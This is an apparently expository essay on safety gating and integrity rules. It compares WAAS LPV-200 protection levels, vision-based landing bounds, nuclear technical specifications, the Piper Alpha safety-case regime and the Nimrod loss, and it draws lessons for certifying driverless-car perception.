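For LPV-200, the probability of hazardously misleading information may not exceed 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million. Information is hazardously misleading if the true error exceeds the protection level for longer than the time to alert and the pilot gets no warning. A wrong protection level therefore counts as a failure even if the aircraft is still within the alert limit.

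The bound reaches the cockpit in five steps.

1. Reference stations at surveyed positions receive the satellite signals. There were 38 in 2008.
2. Master stations compare the signals with those positions. They calculate corrections and error bounds for each satellite and for the ionosphere, the charged layer of the atmosphere that delays the signals.
3. Satellites in fixed positions above the equator broadcast the results.
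4. The aircraft's receiver combines the error bounds with the geometry of the satellites in view to get its protection levels.
5. It compares these with the alert limits and tells the pilot which type of approach is available.

A receiver that loses LPV-200 can often still offer LNAV, so the pilot gets a restricted service instead of none. The receiver doesn't return to LPV-200 until the pilot starts a new approach, so the guidance can't switch back and forth near the ground.

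### A quarter of a year in Barrow

The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) shows how this worked at Barrow, in northern Alaska, from October to December 2025. The vertical error stayed below 1.96 metres 95% of the time. The vertical protection level was far higher, staying below 33.7 metres 99% of the time, just inside the 35-metre limit. LPV-200 was available 98.93% of the time, so pilots were without it for roughly 24 hours in 92 days.

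Disturbances in the ionosphere caused many of the interruptions across the network. On 2 October, a geomagnetic storm reduced LPV-200 coverage in Alaska for a total of 75 minutes and in the continental United States for 65 minutes. When WAAS detects such a disturbance, it raises its error bounds, the protection levels grow, and receivers withdraw the service. The system loses permission whenever it can't continuously prove compliance, even if nobody has shown that a position is wrong.

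This caution can rule out operations that past performance suggests are safe. By 2008, WAAS had never shown a vertical error above 12 metres in operational service, and automatic landing requires a protection level of 12 metres or less. The FAA still didn't allow automatic landing, because "past vertical error statistics are not a sufficient basis for approval". Cruise and Waymo both defended their cars with good overall records, an argument that would fail the FAA's standard. The standard is right, because the protection level has to hold even in a storm worse than any on record.

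Proving the limit by testing alone would be slow. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 15 million approaches without a failure. At 150 seconds per approach, one station would need 71 years to collect that much data. All 38 stations together could collect it in under two years, but a single storm affects many of them at once, so their readings aren't independent. The FAA therefore needs a model of the errors as well as the measurements.

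### Can a camera compute such a bound?

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, tried to transfer the method to a landing camera. A neural network marks the corners of the runway in the image, and software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The protection level for each direction is:

PL = *g* × λ + *k* × σ

The first term covers a fault, such as a corner in the wrong place. A misplaced corner usually doesn't fit with the others, and a check rejects the image if the mismatch is too large. λ is the size of fault, measured by the mismatch it causes, that the check could still miss with the probability the risk budget allows. *g* is how far the position moves per unit of mismatch, assuming the worst corner and direction. The second term covers ordinary noise. σ is the standard deviation of the position error,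 and *k* is the number of standard deviations the permitted risk requires, about 4.6 in their example.

They tested this only in simulation, with a runway 3 km long and a camera 1 km away. With four corners, the bound on the distance along the approach was over 400 metres. With 30 points along the runway edges, it fell below 26 metres. These bounds allowed a risk of 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times the WAAS limit for an approach.

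The number is only as reliable as the fault rate used to calculate it. Engineers can estimate this rate for satellites from years of monitoring, but Bruvik and colleagues note that nobody has a comparable model for a neural network that marks runway corners. They assumed that the network misplaces each corner once in 10,000 images and that these faults are independent.

Both assumptions matter a great deal. With four corners, the method can cover only one misplaced corner at a time, so the chance of two or more has to fit within the permitted risk of 10⁻⁵. At a rate of one fault in 10,000 per corner, that chance is 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is small enough. At about one in 770, it reaches 10⁻⁵ and the method can't give a bound. A network could plausibly exceed that fault rate in fog.

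The faults may not be independent either. If an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, the network could mark all four corners of the wrong one. Those corners would fit together, so the check would pass, but the position would be off by the distance between the runways.

Engineers could measure the fault rate by testing the system on images. By the formula for a test without failures, 29,956 independent images with no misplaced corner would support an upper bound of one in 10,000. But that result would apply only to the conditions in those images, and the bound has to hold in the conditions the aircraft is flying through.

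*Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about navigation generally. A calculated risk depends on assumptions about normal errors, the correlations between them, the possible faults and how often those faults occur. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the calculated risk can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose a system averages two sensors of equal quality, treats their errors as independent and sets its error bound for a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the errors actually have a correlation of 0.8, the real risk is about 10⁻⁴, some 500 times higher. The current position may still be accurate, so nobody would notice the higher risk.

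Conformal prediction, the method used to set the cautious threshold for the robot monitor, doesn't need a detailed error model, but it can't support a claim of risk below about one divided by the number of calibration runs. Matching the WAAS figure would take calibration data from about five million approaches.

*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) proposes locating vehicles in road tunnels with cameras and a fibre-optic cable that picks up vibrations. The system has nominal, degraded and fallback states, and it leaves the nominal state when its error bound exceeds the alert limit. The paper calls this a "candidate" bound until measurements show how often the bound holds, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it raises an alarm. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023), a study of landing sites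 for air taxis, notes that aviation has no standard method for assessing the integrity of camera navigation. Its design uses the camera for navigation only when the camera system's own integrity risk meets the requirement.

These attempts all concern position, where the error is a distance. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian produces no position to put a bound around. The closest equivalent would be a distance within which the road is clear with a stated probability. In the earlier example, a car at 70 km/h needed 77 metres to stop in fog, so it would slow down whenever its clear distance fell below that. This distance would be useful, but calculating it requires an error model that gives the probability of the detector missing someone in the present conditions, and that model is missing.

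Perception systems also have less time to respond than WAAS. A 6.2-second delay is acceptable in WAAS partly because receivers smooth their data over 100 seconds, so a fault appears as an offset in the position and doesn't suddenly move the aircraft sideways. A detector can lose a pedestrian from one frame to the next, and a car at 70 km/h travels 120 metres in 6.2 seconds.

### Nuclear plants: deciding before the pump breaks

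Engineers at a nuclear plant usually know when a pump has failed, but a manager who shuts the plant down loses the company a great deal of money. US plants therefore set out in advance, in their technical specifications, when they must shut down. The company proposes these specifications when it applies for a licence, and they become part of the licence once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves them.

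The specifications follow from the plant's safety analysis. In one example from NRC training material, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set that as the limit.

A nuclear plant's specifications set two main kinds of limit. Safety limits protect the physical barriers that hold back radioactivity. If a plant exceeds one, it must shut down. It can't restart without formal permission from the NRC (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment and performance needed to run safely. When a reactor doesn't meet one of these, federal regulations (eCFR) require the operator to shut it down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit.

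Suppose one of a plant's two emergency cooling pumps fails at 6 pm on a Friday, and the specifications allow 72 hours (an illustrative figure) for the repair. The plant may keep running over the weekend, but if the pump still doesn't work at 6 pm on Monday, the operator has to begin shutting down. Nobody has to argue then about whether one pump is safe enough, because engineers and the regulator decided this before anyone knew which pump would fail or what electricity would cost that week.

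The rule applies before the plant has lost its cooling. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter to operators that most of these conditions require every redundant safety component to work, so that the plant can withstand one further failure. The same principle would restrict a driverless car when it loses one of two independent sensors, even if the other still detects everyone.

The specifications can also cover events that nobody foresaw. Under one plant's document at the NRC, if circumstances go beyond those in a specification, the plant must go to hot shutdown immediately and to cold shutdown within the next 36 hours, unless corrective measures bring it back within the permitted conditions. The chain reaction has stopped in both states, but the reactor is still hot in hot shutdown and has cooled in cold shutdown. A car company could write a similar document, as in this invented example.

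| What must hold | Restriction if it doesn't | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Both front cameras work | No faster than 50 km/h | Until the end of the trip |
| The lens cleaner works | No driving in rain | None |
| The miss rate at dusk is below 7% | No driving at dusk | 24 hours |
| Any failure not on this list | The car returns to its depot | Until the end of the trip |

Allowing time for a repair can be safer than shutting down immediately, because a shutdown has its own dangers. In *Issue 59*, the nuclear regulator NRC compared an immediate shutdown with continued operation when part of the emergency cooling is out of order. In its data, each reactor lost feedwater, its normal water supply, an average of 0.58 times a year. Three days of continued operation therefore carry about a 0.5% chance of such a loss. If shutting down is more likely than that to interrupt the supply, finishing a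 three-day repair first is safer, at least for this kind of event. A driverless car has the same problem when it can stop immediately only in a dangerous place.

Fixed rules remove the argument about whether to shut down, but people under pressure can still argue about whether a component is "operable", so the system depends on them answering honestly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency feedwater pumps started, but closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators for eight minutes. In a 1980 letter, the NRC had to clarify the term and asked operators to make sure they applied it properly. The NRC's *Operability Guidance* still helps staff decide whether equipment is operable.

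The comparison fails for perception. An engineer can run a pump and measure its flow, but a detector that misses people in dark clothing has no broken part, and every item on a list of required equipment would pass inspection. A second pump also protects against many faults, but a second network trained on the same data may miss the same person as the first. The method still suits sensors and other hardware. It can also cover the detector if the list includes measured performance, as in the third row of the table, but only for the conditions in which someone measures it.

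### Piper Alpha: no accepted safety case, no operation

On 6 July 1988 gas explosions and fires on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the connected pipelines while Piper Alpha burned, because their managers hesitated to stop production. Technical specifications like those of a nuclear plant could have settled in advance whether the pump could run without its safety valve and when the neighbouring platforms had to stop pumping.

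Cullen's central recommendation was to require the operator or owner of every installation to prepare a safety case and submit it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The 2005 regulations replaced a first set from 1992, and HSE's guide to the 2005 regulations states that operating without a current, accepted safety case is an offence. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), HSE and the responsible government minister jointly decide whether to accept a safety case.

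The rule puts the burden of proof on the company. A platform may not operate until the regulator accepts the company's argument, so an inspector can keep it closed without finding a defect. California's permits for driverless cars work in a similar way.

It is harder to show that the regime has saved lives. No fire or explosion on a British platform since Piper Alpha in 1988 has killed a comparable number of people, but Piper Alpha was also the only disaster of its size in the first 21 years of British offshore production, which began in 1967. If the rate had stayed at one such disaster every 21 years, the chance of none in the next 38 years would be about 16%.

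After the disaster, operators also fitted emergency valves to pipelines, and responsibility for offshore safety moved from the energy ministry to HSE. Gas leaks would be a better measure because they are frequent enough to count, but systematic reporting began only in the early 1990s, after Cullen had recommended it, so there is no reliable figure from before the disaster for comparison. The offshore regime is therefore good evidence that an industry can work under a permission rule, but much weaker evidence that the rule itself prevents deaths.

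A platform also changes less often than a perception component. It stands in one place for decades, and its main hazards, such as gas near a source of ignition, follow from well-understood physics. A car company may install a new network every few weeks. The 2015 regulations allow some revisions of a safety case to take effect without acceptance, and a car regulator would similarly need to decide which changes require acceptance. This would be difficult, because retraining a network on a few thousand extra images looks like a minor change but could make the detector worse at finding road workers. It would be better to base the decision on test results for each condition than on the size of the change.

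The people at risk also differ. Offshore workers live with the hazard and can report a leaking valve or a missing permit, whereas pedestrians don't know which software version an approaching vehicle is running.

### Nimrod: the safety case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, led the official inquiry. In *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry audience that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because they couldn't reach that part of the aircraft and no automatic extinguisher covered it.

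The Nimrod's safety case was completed only 18 months before the aircraft was lost. The defence company BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), condemned the safety case. Its central finding, according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, was that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

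BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards on its list open and 30% unclassified. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was among them, but nobody had resolved it, and the aircraft kept flying.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure largely to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the safety case became a documentation exercise instead of an analysis.

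Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to judge that evidence gently. Safety cases are prone to it because the people building them have to find support for the claim that the system is acceptably safe. Favourable test results count as progress, but finding a new hazard creates more work and may make the team miss its deadline. The argument looks finished when every claim has some evidence, even if nobody has tried to find flaws in it.

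A long record without accidents makes the bias worse because it feels like strong evidence. If a fleet has flown for 30 years without a particular kind of fire, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one such fire every ten years. The record is even weaker evidence if the fleet has changed during those years. Part of the Nimrod's fire risk, for example, came from a modification for refuelling in flight.

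### Writing down why the claim may be false

One remedy is to make the search for objections part of the safety case. For each claim, the team records every reason it can find that the claim might be false. Safety engineers call these reasons defeaters. The claim doesn't count as supported until someone has answered each defeater with evidence that it is wrong, a change to the system, a narrower claim, or a signed decision to accept the risk.

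SMIRK, the simulated braking system, is an example of how this could work. Its safety case includes the claim that the component identifies pedestrians as required. The objections below are new, and the answers to them come from the developers' data.

| Why the claim may be false | What the data show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network may be too slow | The slowest image took 51.6 ms, within the limit | Objection answered |
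| The filter may reject people in unfamiliar clothes | It makes the component miss the road worker in about 9% of nearby images | Claim false for road workers |
| Misses may come in clusters | 2.3% of sequences were in breach, against a limit of 1% | Claim false |
| The component may miss girls | The test images contained no girls | Objection still open |

A reviewer starting from the left-hand column would have found two reasons to refuse the component. The open objection in the last row is equally useful, because reviewers at the gate can see from it what evidence to request next. Under the usual approach, the argument does not show that there is no data on girls.

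The method can fail in the same way as the original safety case. A team under pressure can list objections it knows it can answer, or leave the difficult ones open indefinitely, as happened with the Nimrod's hazards. Each open objection needs a deadline and a restriction that takes effect if nobody answers it in time. It also helps to assign the search for objections to people who benefit from finding them, such as testers outside the project.

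Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases", a name that draws attention to what could go wrong. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles for them: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He included "home-grown" because the Ministry of Defence had contracted out the work. The people who operate and maintain a system know things about it that a contractor doesn't, but they are likely to start out believing it is safe. It therefore makes sense for them to write the case and for outsiders to look for flaws in it.

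Recording objections is necessary for perception systems, but it achieves less than it could have for the Nimrod. An engineer who suspected a fire hazard could have opened the aircraft's fuselage and found fuel pipes close to a hot duct, whereas inspecting a neural network won't show that it will miss a road worker. Answering most objections to a perception claim requires new test data, and nobody will think of some important objections until the system encounters the case on the road.

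### The four rules compared

The satellite receiver has the most complete gate, with a measurable trigger, an automatic response and a deadline in seconds. This is possible because WAAS measures its own errors all day at known positions. Where the trigger requires human judgement, the rule has to specify who decides and by when. No such rule took effect for the Nimrod. The last row adds California's freeway order against Waymo for comparison.

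| Case | Trigger | Authority | Deadline | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite approach (LPV-200) | Protection level exceeds alert limit | The receiver, automatically | 6.2 seconds | Level back within the limit, and a new approach |
| US nuclear plant | Required equipment fails, or the plant exceeds a safety limit | The operator, bound by its licence | The permitted repair time, or at once | Equipment works again; after a safety-limit breach, NRC permission |
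| British offshore platform | No accepted safety case | HSE and the minister jointly | Before operation begins | Acceptance of the safety case |
| Nimrod, before the loss | Open hazards, which did not ground it | Ministry of Defence, which also ran the fleet | None that took effect | Never arose |
| Waymo on California freeways | Finding of an imminent hazard | California DMV | Immediate | Evidence that the fix is effective |
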